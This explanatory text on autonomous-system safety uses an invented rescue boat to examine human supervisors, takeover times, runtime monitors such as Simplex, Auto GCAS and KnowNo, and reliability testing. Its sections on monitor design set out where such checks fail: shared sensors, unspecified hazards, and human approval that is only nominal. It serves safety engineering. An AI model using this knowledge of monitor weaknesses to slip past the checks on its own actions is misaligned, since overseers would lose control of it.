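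A detector might miss swimmers who float face down because images of them are labelled "nobody" in its training data. This is a training deficiency whatever made the labels wrong, but the remedy depends on the cause. Labellers who can't recognise a face-down swimmer need training, or they will repeat the mistake in the next data set. If they labelled every frame correctly and a conversion program mixed up the labels, engineers have to fix that program.

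In the last case, engineers compress a good model to fit the boat's computer. The original misses 5 of 100 face-down swimmers at night, and the compressed version misses 40. If such swimmers make up 0.1% of the test set, the overall miss rate rises by only 0.035 percentage points. The compressed model meets its specification if the designers had agreed to accept any rise of less than 0.5 points. The mistake is then a design error, because the limit covers only the average. If the designers had set a limit for each group of swimmers, the extra misses would be an implementation bug. They are a training deficiency if the engineers trained the model further after compressing it, because the compressed version is then itself the trained model.

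### The objection to single causes

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer whose work led to STPA, argues that looking for a single cause of an accident misleads investigators. She attributes accidents in complex systems to interactions between parts that may each work as intended, and to weak control of those interactions by managers and regulators. Investigators decide somewhat arbitrarily how far back to trace the causes, and they tend to stop at the person closest to the accident. Other safety researchers make similar arguments.

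Tempe is good evidence for this view. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg and discarded her earlier positions each time. Either problem would have mattered less without the other. The software also held back the brakes so that the operator could act, while the operator left the driving to the software. It makes little sense to single out one factor in either pair as the cause of Herzberg's death.

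But the four questions are meant for choosing remedies, so they don't have to identify a single cause or assign blame. A design error calls for a new specification, a bug for corrected code, a deficient model for better data or a better objective, and untrained people for instruction and practice. Herzberg might have survived if Uber had left the Volvo's automatic braking on, kept a record of her earlier positions, or made sure that the operator watched the road. Uber could do all three without deciding which omission was the "real" cause.

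The NTSB did much the same. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision as contributing factors. It addressed its six recommendations to the federal road-safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of state vehicle agencies and Uber, and none to operators.

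The objection is partly right. The four questions don't cover why an organisation let the errors through. The NTSB traced Uber's failings to an inadequate safety culture, and engineers could answer all four questions about the car without noticing this. They could also examine each part separately and miss a dangerous combination, so an analysis such as STPA is still necessary. A company that investigates itself may also stop at the first answer that suits it. Investigators should therefore answer all four questions every time, even if some answers are "not known".

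### Liability

Knowing the kind of error doesn't settle who is legally liable. The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages. In the University of Bern's *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), the computer scientist Sebastiano Panichella describes a common view that users are responsible for misuse and manufacturers for poor design or technical faults. *Building trust and responsibility into autonomous human-machine teams* (2022) argues that it is often unclear which person is liable, especially when a team keeps reassigning tasks between people and machines. According to the same paper, the English and Scottish Law Commissions would hold the organisations that supply and maintain an automated driving system responsible if the vehicle is autonomous, and the driver responsible otherwise. The paper proposes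 that an inquiry must be able to trace every decision and action of a team to an identifiable person. This may be difficult because two-way communication between people and machines blurs who made a decision, as Walker-Munro and Assaad point out in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* (2022). In one of their hypothetical cases, a pilot attacks a convoy of refugees after sensor drones wrongly identify it as a military target. A court might have to decide whether anyone is liable in civil law for compensation and whether anyone committed a crime.

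## What a human supervisor can and cannot catch

Many safety arguments rely on the operator to notice and step in if the design, the code or the model is wrong. This can work when, for example, a wrong setting sends the rescue boat to search the wrong bay. The operator can see the error on a map, has minutes to correct it and usually loses little by correcting it late. A failure to detect a swimmer is much harder to catch, because nothing prompts the operator to look, and at full speed there are only about two seconds to act.

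### Automation bias, situation awareness and trust

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes two forms. In an error of omission, a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert, like an operator who overlooks a swimmer in plain view on the video. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine, like an operator who steers the boat left as instructed although the video shows a swimmer there.

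Expertise only partly helps a supervisor catch a machine's errors. In a mammogram experiment described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI suggested a wrong answer. Experience made the drop smaller but didn't prevent it. Knowing the product well doesn't guarantee attention either. According to Kahn and colleagues, Tesla's president admitted in an email that while testing the company's Autopilot driver assistance in 2016, he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls.

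Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what will probably happen next. People lose it easily when a machine does the work, because they learn only what the screen shows them. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022) interviewed an expert operator who couldn't tell when one of his robots had a motor fault until he checked on it and saw it hadn't moved. He also said he could do nothing else while steering a robot by joystick.

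Trust is well calibrated when people rely on a machine as much as its reliability in that situation warrants. Too little trust can also be fatal. The crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner they believed was descending, although their combat system had recorded it climbing. Trained people misjudge reliability partly because they rarely see failures. If the boat fails in 1 approach in 1,000, 82% of operators who have watched 200 approaches will have seen no failure, and they can't tell from experience alone whether the true rate is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

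Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that mental states such as trust and situation awareness are hard to define precisely or measure directly. The best evidence about supervision therefore comes from observing what people do.

### How quickly people take over

In automated driving, takeover time runs from a request or a critical event to the moment the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 mean or median times from 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The times vary widely between experiments. Drivers averaged 0.87 seconds in one where they had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign, and 19.8 seconds in another that gave them a 60-second countdown.

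Drivers took over faster in urgent situations, when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, and when the takeover request used sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or looking at another task. Age had no consistent effect.

People also tend to take longer when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with 3 seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average to take over, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) puts the increase at 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per extra second of warning. A driver who takes over slowly in a calm situation might therefore have been able to do it faster. A fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. According to one review, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully,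 and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

Average response times don't show the slow responses, which matter most for safety. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, warn that individual drivers may take much longer than the mean and that collisions are outliers. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025) gives 2.72 seconds as the average of the study means. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve, these figures imply that half of all drivers respond within 2.4 seconds, 95% within 5.3 and 99% within 7.4.

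By this rough calculation, an operator with 2.4 seconds would be too late about half the time. The boat would have to slow to about 8 metres per second to give 99% of operators enough time. Even that is optimistic, because people in an experiment know something is likely to happen, whereas the boat's operator gets no alert when the detector misses a swimmer.

The danger doesn't end when the driver takes over. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. In 2,031 of the takeovers they analysed, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision (how long until the two vehicles would collide at their current speeds) was shorter in the five seconds after the assistance switched off than in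 the five seconds before.

This doesn't prove that the drivers made things worse, because the gap was already shrinking and would have kept shrinking for a moment whoever braked. The data also can't show how often people miss a problem altogether, because they leave out drivers who should have taken over but didn't.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People are poor at monitoring a machine that works reliably for hours. In a laboratory experiment published in 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people do two tasks by hand while automation monitored simulated engine gauges. The participants missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. A better machine can also make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and did worse,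 than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect.

Telling drivers to pay attention doesn't always work. Kahn and colleagues report that the US road-safety regulator found at least 13 fatal crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in which foreseeable misuse by the driver apparently played a role. The regulator concluded that the design didn't do enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla recalled two million cars in December 2023 to add controls and alerts, and four months later the regulator opened an investigation that covered this update.

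A better machine can improve the team's performance even if the supervisor becomes less attentive. If a detector misses 10% of swimmers and the operator catches 70% of those, the team misses 3%. If a new detector misses 3% and the less attentive operator catches only 40% of those, the team misses 1.8%.

The danger is greatest when a test team switches off the machine's own protection and relies on the supervisor instead. In August 2024, an autonomous vessel under test collided with a rowing boat in Baltimore. The US Coast Guard found that the vessel's anti-collision function was disabled and that the observers were inattentive. Either safeguard might have prevented the collision. Uber's test car in Tempe had the same weakness, because the Volvo's automatic braking was off and the operator was looking down. A team that disables a protective function should assume that its observers will sometimes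 be inattentive, and should choose a speed and a stretch of water where a lapse won't hurt anyone.

### When both miss the same swimmer

Suppose the boat's detector misses 3% of swimmers and the operator, watching the video, misses 10% of all swimmers. If these misses were independent, together they would miss 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.3% of swimmers. But fog and foam hide swimmers from both, and the operator looks less carefully when there is no alert. If the operator misses 60% of the swimmers the detector misses, together they miss 0.03 × 0.60 = 1.8%, six times as many.

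Out of 10,000 swimmers, that gives the following numbers.

| | Operator sees the swimmer | Operator misses the swimmer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds the swimmer | 8,880 | 820 | 9,700 |
| Detector misses the swimmer | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

If the detector and the operator missed swimmers independently, their individual totals would not change, but only 30 swimmers would be missed by both, instead of 180. Testing the detector and the operator separately therefore can't reveal the difference, because with these totals the number missed by both could be anything from 0 to 300.

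To find out, engineers have to show operators footage of swimmers the detector missed, without alerts and mixed in with ordinary footage. Estimating the 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 92 such swimmers. Since the detector misses only 3% of swimmers, engineers need recordings of about 3,100 to find that many.

A different point of view helps more than a second person at the same screen. If a helicopter crew misses only 20% of the 180 remaining swimmers, the team misses 36 out of 10,000.

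The operator in this example is still useful, because missing 1.8% is better than missing 3%. That holds only if the operator can add stops but can't cancel them. Suppose the operator can cancel, and cancels 5% of the correct stops after mistaking a swimmer for foam. The boat then fails to stop for another 485 swimmers, bringing the total to 665, more than twice as many as the detector would miss alone. But if the operator can't cancel at all, the boat might stay stopped whenever the detector mistakes a wave for a person. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator cancel a stop only once the boat has stopped.

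### Are people and AI better together?

Losses of this kind are common in experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

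Human-AI combinations outperformed both people and AI working alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One study found both patterns with the same experimental design.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

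Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they covered.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if one counts only the studies from 2022 and 2023, but newer results make it less likely that the problem was going away. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Humans and AI together again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the results allow the second comparison. AI agents did most of this review, including extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

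These averages are weak evidence about supervising a moving machine. About 85% of the 2024 results come from tasks in which people chose from a fixed set of options. The experiments also mostly measured average performance, but a supervisor may be worth having if they prevent one rare disaster, even if they make many small mistakes.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it fits what happened in a field trial with robots.

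### Search missions with and without an operator

The operator who couldn't see motor faults took part in a study of 16 search missions modelled on a robotics competition. Four were earlier runs in caves. The other 12 were six pairs of half-hour runs on an outdoor course. In each pair, one of two expert operators first directed a team of three or four ground robots, then let the robots search the same course alone. Each run had 16 hidden objects, such as ropes, drills and a mannequin representing a survivor.

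| | With operator | Robots alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Safety-related stops | 2 | 3 |
| Area covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |

Even when the robots searched "alone", the operator confirmed their detections, and a safety observer followed each robot and could stop it. Most of the difference in objects found came from a single pair of runs, in which the robots found 14 objects when the operator helped them through a narrow passage and 7 when they got stuck there without that help. There were two stops in the operator-assisted runs and three in the others, too few to show that operators made the missions safer.

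The interviews are better evidence of how operators prevented damage. One operator recognised that a playground on the course was dangerous and kept other robots out of it. Another separated two robots that were getting too close. In a run without operator control, a four-legged robot walked into a grassy area and fell. The operator said he would have moved it away, which might have prevented the fall.

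Taking over could also damage the robots, as it did in an earlier cave run when operators who didn't trust them made them roll over. Directing the robots was significantly more demanding than letting them search alone. Both operators, who had each done about 100 runs, thought more highly of the robots' abilities after watching them work alone.

In the runs with an operator, the robots spent 70% of the time following priorities the operator had set while working out their own movements. The operators were most useful when they planned minutes ahead and knew something the robots didn't. The trial provides little evidence that people can also catch a mistake two seconds before a collision.

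### Should a person have to approve lethal acts?

Some governments and organisations want people to control irreversible decisions. US military policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", though this needn't mean approving every shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross goes further and wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

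There are good reasons for such rules. Waiting for approval often does little harm compared with a mistaken strike. A person may also know something that isn't in the machine's data, such as a ceasefire that began an hour ago. And if someone has to approve the strike, it is easier to hold a person responsible for it.

Critics reply that approval is often a formality. In March 2026, Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times that having a person merely approve what the machine proposes is bad design and offers no protection. The person's attention and skills fade because the job consists mostly of doing nothing. He considers the illusion of oversight worse than no oversight, because it makes people confident without giving them control.

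His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often halted with poorly explained error messages that rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing P to proceed, dozens or even hundreds of times a day. Its software had serious flaws, and six patients received overdoses, three of them fatal.

The Therac-25 accidents show only that human approval fails when operators can't tell a dangerous message from a harmless one. But the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado aircraft in 2003 had completed their training and had about a minute to decide, and still fired. Kahn and colleagues conclude that a human in the loop can't prevent all errors, but that properly calibrated technical and human safeguards offer the best chance of reducing the risks.

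Measurement can settle part of this dispute. An armed force could mix fake requests in with the real ones, each of which a careful person should refuse and the machine can't carry out. Human approval is a real safeguard if people refuse 90 out of 100 of these, and nominal if they refuse 2. The test has to run at the pace of real operations, because someone who receives 80 requests an hour has 45 seconds for each. If people refuse too few, commanders should restrict where, when and against what the machine may act, and stop counting the approval as protection.

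### Time, information, authority and workload

Designers can often give the operator more time to decide. If a boat brakes on a weak detection and then prompts the operator to choose whether to continue, the operator has a minute instead of two seconds. The boat will also make some needless stops, each of which slightly delays the rescue.

The operator also needs information that the machine didn't use, or they will tend to repeat its mistakes. A thermal camera or a radio link to the helicopter crew provides this, but a box drawn around a detected swimmer only shows what the machine detected. Explanations from the machine made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

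Authority means that the operator's stop command takes effect immediately and that nobody punishes the operator for a reasonable stop that turns out to be unnecessary. If a company ranks operators by how few stops they order, they will hesitate to order one when delay is most dangerous.

An operator's workload can be too high or too low. Suppose each boat needs its operator 10% of the time, at unpredictable moments. When one boat needs attention, the chance that at least one other does too is 27% with four boats and 52% with eight. One of the expert operators in the search trial put the limit at four robots for a half-hour mission. But Wang and Pinto cite evidence that performance also drops when people have too little to do, so giving an operator only one reliable boat to watch doesn't solve the problem. Planning the next search area would give that operator useful work, as long as the boat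 doesn't depend on them to spot a swimmer while they plan.

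## Runtime monitors and fallback behaviour

When the invented rescue boat is at full speed, its operator has about two seconds to stop it. A computer can check the boat's speed and distance ten times a second and brake by itself. A runtime monitor is a component that checks a system during operation and can trigger a safer behaviour. This fallback is either a simpler behaviour or a handover to a person.

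### The Simplex arrangement

Lui Sha pioneered the best-known design of this kind, called Simplex. It pairs a complex controller, which may be a neural network that nobody can fully verify, with a backup controller simple enough to verify. On the boat, the complex controller plans the approach to a swimmer and the backup only brakes. Several times a second, the software goes through these steps:

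1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor calculates where the boat would be a moment later if it followed that command.
3. The monitor checks whether the backup could still prevent harm from there.
4. If it could, a switch passes the command on to the engine. If not, the backup takes over.

The designers also need a rule for giving control back. Without one, the boat might brake, accelerate and brake again several times a second.

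Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that the safety proof doesn't depend on how the complex controller works. Engineers can retrain the boat's planner every week without repeating the proof, as long as the monitor, the backup and the switch stay the same. ASTM F3269, a standard for unmanned aircraft, sets out how to use this approach, and its second edition also allows for filters that adjust a command instead of replacing it. Such a filter might slow the boat to 8 metres per second where Simplex would brake fully.

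Hobbs and colleagues advise against a monitor if a simple controller could do the whole job. A monitor costs money, needs testing and adds parts that can fail.

### Recoverable states

A state is recoverable if the backup can still prevent harm from there. For the boat, the speed limit from the STPA example (see "Design errors"), which lets it stop 6 metres short of a swimmer, defines the recoverable set. With distance d in metres and speed v in metres per second, the set is

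R = {(d, v) : d ≥ 6 + v²/3}

A boat 50 metres from a swimmer and moving at 12 metres per second hasn't hurt anyone yet, but it has crossed the 54-metre boundary and can no longer stop in time.

Suppose the boat is 55 metres away and the planner proposes to continue at 12 metres per second. A tenth of a second later, the boat would be at 53.8 metres, outside R, so the backup starts braking immediately. The detector finds swimmers at 90 metres, which leaves the planner about three seconds to slow down or steer away before the monitor intervenes.

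The boundary is safe only if the figures used to calculate it are accurate. If the boat actually brakes at 1.2 metres per second squared and starts braking at 55 metres, it is still moving at 3.5 metres per second when it reaches the swimmer. Engineers should therefore use the lowest braking rate they expect. At 1.2 metres per second squared, the boundary moves out to 66 metres, and the planner has two seconds instead of three.

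### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies the same principle to human pilots. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

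The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began a recovery. It compares this path with a stored map of the terrain, plus a safety buffer, and intervenes when the two meet. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. It ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground, and pilots can interrupt it.

The system's designers required it first to do no harm, then not to interfere, and only then to prevent collisions. It stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a wrong navigation reading could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull into the ground.

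To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before it would be too late to avoid the ground. They chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds because they reasoned that an alert pilot would already have acted by then. Auto GCAS therefore has to act within the last 1.5 seconds in which a recovery can still succeed.

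The official record is good. Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure, which puts the failure rate under test conditions below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the totals may come from different years. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system in May 2026.

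The Air Force Research Laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 pilot deaths from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. That figure is harder to check than the saves, and it doesn't cover other dangers. According to the Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, the system relies on GPS and a terrain database, so it presumably can't avoid a new mast that isn't in the database.

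### The learned pilots of the X-62A

An opponent in a dogfight is harder to map than the ground. In 2023, the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, let machine-learning agents fly a modified F-16, the X-62A, against a crewed F-16.

The agents had won five out of five simulated fights against human pilots, but Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they had not yet learned to respect combat training rules or the limits of the airframe. Engineers added structural limits before the real flights. Breaking Defense (2024) mentions safety algorithms that the team sometimes revised within a day, and reports DARPA's statement that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. Separate software can enforce a limit by blocking a command whatever the agent proposes, whereas a limit the agent has learned is only as reliable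 as its training.

Safety pilots aboard could disengage the agent independently. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that they never had to during the dogfights. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, the aircraft were 1.1 seconds apart, so a safety pilot would have had to recognise a bad manoeuvre well before then. The team built up to these encounters gradually, starting with defensive manoeuvres.

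The programme's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots didn't have to take over in the 21 earlier test flights either. The true takeover rate could still be as high as 13% of flights (the 95% upper limit). That limit assumes an unchanging system, but the team changed over 100,000 lines of software during that period. DARPA (2023) also acknowledged some differences between the flights and the simulations. The flights show that a bounded agent can fly safely under expert supervision, but not how safe it would be without the safety pilots.

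### Monitoring what the machine perceives

The boat's monitor needs the distance to the swimmer. If the monitor and the planner rely on the same detector, and it misses the swimmer, the monitor will allow full speed ahead. Engineers can check perception itself in several ways.

One approach is to detect unfamiliar inputs. For example, engineers can train a second network to compress camera frames and rebuild them. It accurately rebuilds frames that resemble its training data but does poorly on others, so a large difference between the original and rebuilt frames suggests that the detector's training didn't cover the scene (a distribution shift). But the detector can still be wrong about a familiar-looking frame. For instance, a swimmer covered in foam may look just like the foam that was common in the training data.

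How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm itself. The novelty filter in the SMIRK braking system kept the car from braking for unfamiliar objects. The rescue boat should instead slow down when a scene is unfamiliar, because missing a swimmer is worse than a needless delay.

Engineers can also train several detectors separately and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Synergistic Simplex* that such uncertainty estimates can flag unreliable outputs but give no deterministic guarantee of safety. Detectors trained on the same wrong labels may all give the same wrong answer, so their disagreement would not trigger a warning.

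Comparing different kinds of sensor is usually more informative. If the camera detects nothing but the radar detects an object 70 metres ahead, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The boat can brake if either sensor reports something, which detects more swimmers but also makes it brake for false alarms from either sensor. The repaired MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX instead stays off when its two sensors disagree, because its automatic action was itself the danger.

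A monitor can also have its own, verifiable perception. Perception Simplex, the predecessor of the design by Bansal and colleagues, uses laser ranging (LiDAR) and a conventional algorithm to check whether a self-driving car's learned perception has missed an obstacle. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. On the boat, with the invented values k = 0.005 and b = 0.1 metres, a head 0.25 metres above the water is sure to be detected only within 30 metres. The boat could then safely travel at no more than 8.5 metres per second, even with no delay before braking. Waves might reduce that further or invalidate the guarantee altogether.

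Perception Simplex can only respond with a full stop, which is often excessive. In the 2026 version, the monitor first sends the planner the limit its plan would break and requests a new plan. The car stops only if the new plan also fails the check. The monitor may also use some learned outputs, such as the positions of lane markings, under conditions that Bansal and colleagues derive. Their proof that the chosen action is always safe assumes that the checking procedure is sound, that the car starts in a recoverable state and that the safety software operates within the conditions for which it is valid.

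### Asking for help at the right time

When there is time to ask, a machine can leave an uncertain decision to a person. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues at Princeton University and Google DeepMind published in 2023, calibrates how uncertain a robot must be before it asks. A language model lists possible next actions and gives each a probability. Engineers first run it on N example situations whose correct action they know, and record a score for each, 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct action. They choose an acceptable error rate ε and sort the scores from smallest to largest. The threshold q is the score in position

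k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 1 − q. If exactly one is left, the robot does it. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose N = 99 and ε = 0.1, which gives k = 90, and suppose the 90th score is 0.7. The boat then keeps actions with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.48 to approaching from the left, 0.41 to approaching from the right and 0.11 to waiting, two actions remain and the boat asks the operator. If the model gives 0.85 to approaching from the left, only that action remains and the boat takes it.

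The guarantee is that the correct action is among those kept with a probability of at least 1 − ε:

P(correct action ∈ kept actions) ≥ 1 − ε

This guarantee holds even if the language model is bad, because a bad model leads to more questions. But it requires new situations to come from the same distribution as the examples, which a move from summer to winter would violate. The guarantee is also an average across situations, so if 10% of them involve fog, the boat could be right in every clear situation and wrong in every foggy one and still satisfy a 90% guarantee. Because the guarantee also averages over possible sets of examples, an unlucky set of 99 could leave the true rate at about 85%.

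The guarantee doesn't cover a wrong description of the scene, a wrong answer from the operator, or a boat that fails to carry out the right action. It also counts a wasted minute and a death as equal errors. Engineers would want a much smaller ε for lethal errors, but with ε = 0.001 they need at least 999 examples. With fewer, the boat will ask the operator before every move, and the operator may soon answer without looking.

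### The price of a false alarm

If the boat's monitor makes ten checks a second and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks, the boat stops needlessly about every 17 minutes, or 22 times in a six-hour search. Requiring three alarms in a row delays a real stop by only 0.2 seconds, during which the boat travels 2.4 metres at full speed. This filters out brief glitches, but not a breaking wave that looks like a swimmer for a whole second.

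How many false alarms people can accept depends on the consequences of each one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a needless reopening does little harm. During the development of Auto GCAS, by contrast, one pilot said that a single needless recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. To avoid false alarms in its test cars, Uber suppressed emergency braking for a second. A needless stop can also be dangerous, for example if a ship is close behind the boat.

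Designers can let people choose a monitor's sensitivity. Auto GCAS has a normal mode and a low-flying mode, which has smaller buffers and gives less protection. This is better than a choice between full protection and none, provided that pilots remember which mode they are in.

### What gets past a monitor

A monitor can contain errors of all four kinds, but each kind can also get past it. These are examples for the rescue boat.

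| Source | Contained | Not contained |
|---|---|---|
| Design error | The planner's specification allows fast approaches | Nobody identified the propeller as a hazard |
| Implementation bug | The planner confuses knots with metres per second | The monitor reads the wrong braking rate |
| Model training deficiency | A learned policy prefers fast approaches | The detector misses a swimmer and the monitor has no other sensor |
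| Operator training deficiency | The operator orders full speed towards a swimmer | The boat hands control to an operator who has never steered in waves |

Simplex works best against wrong commands, because the monitor can reject one whether a bug, a bad model or a confused person produced it. It doesn't protect against hazards that its designers didn't specify. If the monitor checks only the distance ahead of the bow, the boat can stop correctly, then turn on the spot and injure the swimmer with its propeller. Analyses such as STPA are meant to find such hazards.

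Sharing a sensor with the planner can remove most of a monitor's benefit. If the planner fails in 1 approach in 1,000 and the monitor independently misses 1% of those failures, the boat fails in 1 approach in 100,000. But if half of the planner's failures come from spray on a lens that the monitor also uses, the monitor misses all of those, and the boat fails in about 1 approach in 2,000. MCAS was also a protective function, and a single faulty sensor made it hazardous.

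Handing control to an unprepared person is a poor fallback. By the rough calculation from driving experiments, 99% of people take over within 7.4 seconds, during which the boat would travel 89 metres. It would then need another 54 metres to stop in the right place, so it would have to start the handover 143 metres from the swimmer, long before it detects anyone. The boat should therefore brake to a stop before handing control to the operator.

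### Flying over a city

An aircraft can't just stop, so a delivery drone over a city is recoverable only while it can still reach a safe landing site. If it flies at 15 metres per second and has four minutes of battery left, it can reach sites within 3.6 kilometres in still air, but only 2.4 kilometres against a wind of 5 metres per second. The monitor has to act before the last suitable site is out of range.

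Two robotics professors write in ScienceAlert that an aircraft making an emergency landing must identify possible sites, choose the least risky and get there, perhaps with a fault or in bad weather. The nearest site may be unsafe to use, such as a playground. The drones that failed at the Vivid Sydney festival fell into a harbour, but the same fall over a crowded street could have killed someone.

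Hobbs and colleagues describe two techniques that help. A fixed-wing aircraft can circle in a clear area while it or its operator works out what to do, though only until the fuel runs out. The software can also always store the last escape route that passed its checks, so the aircraft can follow that route if the software can't find a new one. This protects against a planner that fails when a route is needed, but not against a landing site that has filled with people since the check.

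Several dangers can also arise at once. For example, a drone may have to leave its permitted area to avoid hitting the ground, so the designers must decide in advance which limit it may break. Combining all the limits in one monitor can produce better manoeuvres. Separate monitors are easier to verify and replace, but they rely more on the software that chooses between them.

A spacecraft in orbit can fall back to a path that keeps it clear of its target without using its thrusters. When events move faster, help from the ground may arrive too late. Wang and colleagues therefore want an onboard supervisor that can reject or interrupt a learned model's actions. They also want the design to specify who may approve or cancel an action, and what the spacecraft may do by itself if no answer arrives by the deadline.

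## Combining the evidence before people's lives depend on the system

Monitors, tests and training each lower the risk of a mission, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The most direct way to estimate that risk is to run the whole system many times and count the failures.

### What failure-free hours show

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of p failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without a failure is about e^(−pn). Testers usually make the test long enough that a system with an unacceptable rate p would pass only 5% of the time:

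e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n = ln 20 / p ≈ 3/p

If the system runs for 3/p hours without failing, the testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p per hour. To show a rate below one failure in 10,000 hours, they need 30,000 hours without a failure, which is 3.4 years for one boat or six weeks for 30 boats running around the clock. To show a rate below one failure in a billion hours, they need three billion hours, or about 342,000 years for one boat.

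A boat's true failure rate has to be far below p for the boat to have a good chance of passing. If the rate is half of p, the boat has only a 22% chance of finishing the test without a failure, and if it is a tenth of p, the chance is 74%. If the boat fails once, the testers need about 47,000 hours in total, instead of 30,000, to make the same claim.

The same formula works for the invented rescue boat if testers count approaches to a person instead of hours. They would need about 3,000 approaches without a failure to show that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fails.

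### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written by Butler and Finelli at NASA in 1993, applies this kind of reasoning to software such as flight control. It considers a requirement of no more than a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which means an average of ten billion hours between failures. Engineers would wait about 1.14 million years for the first failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

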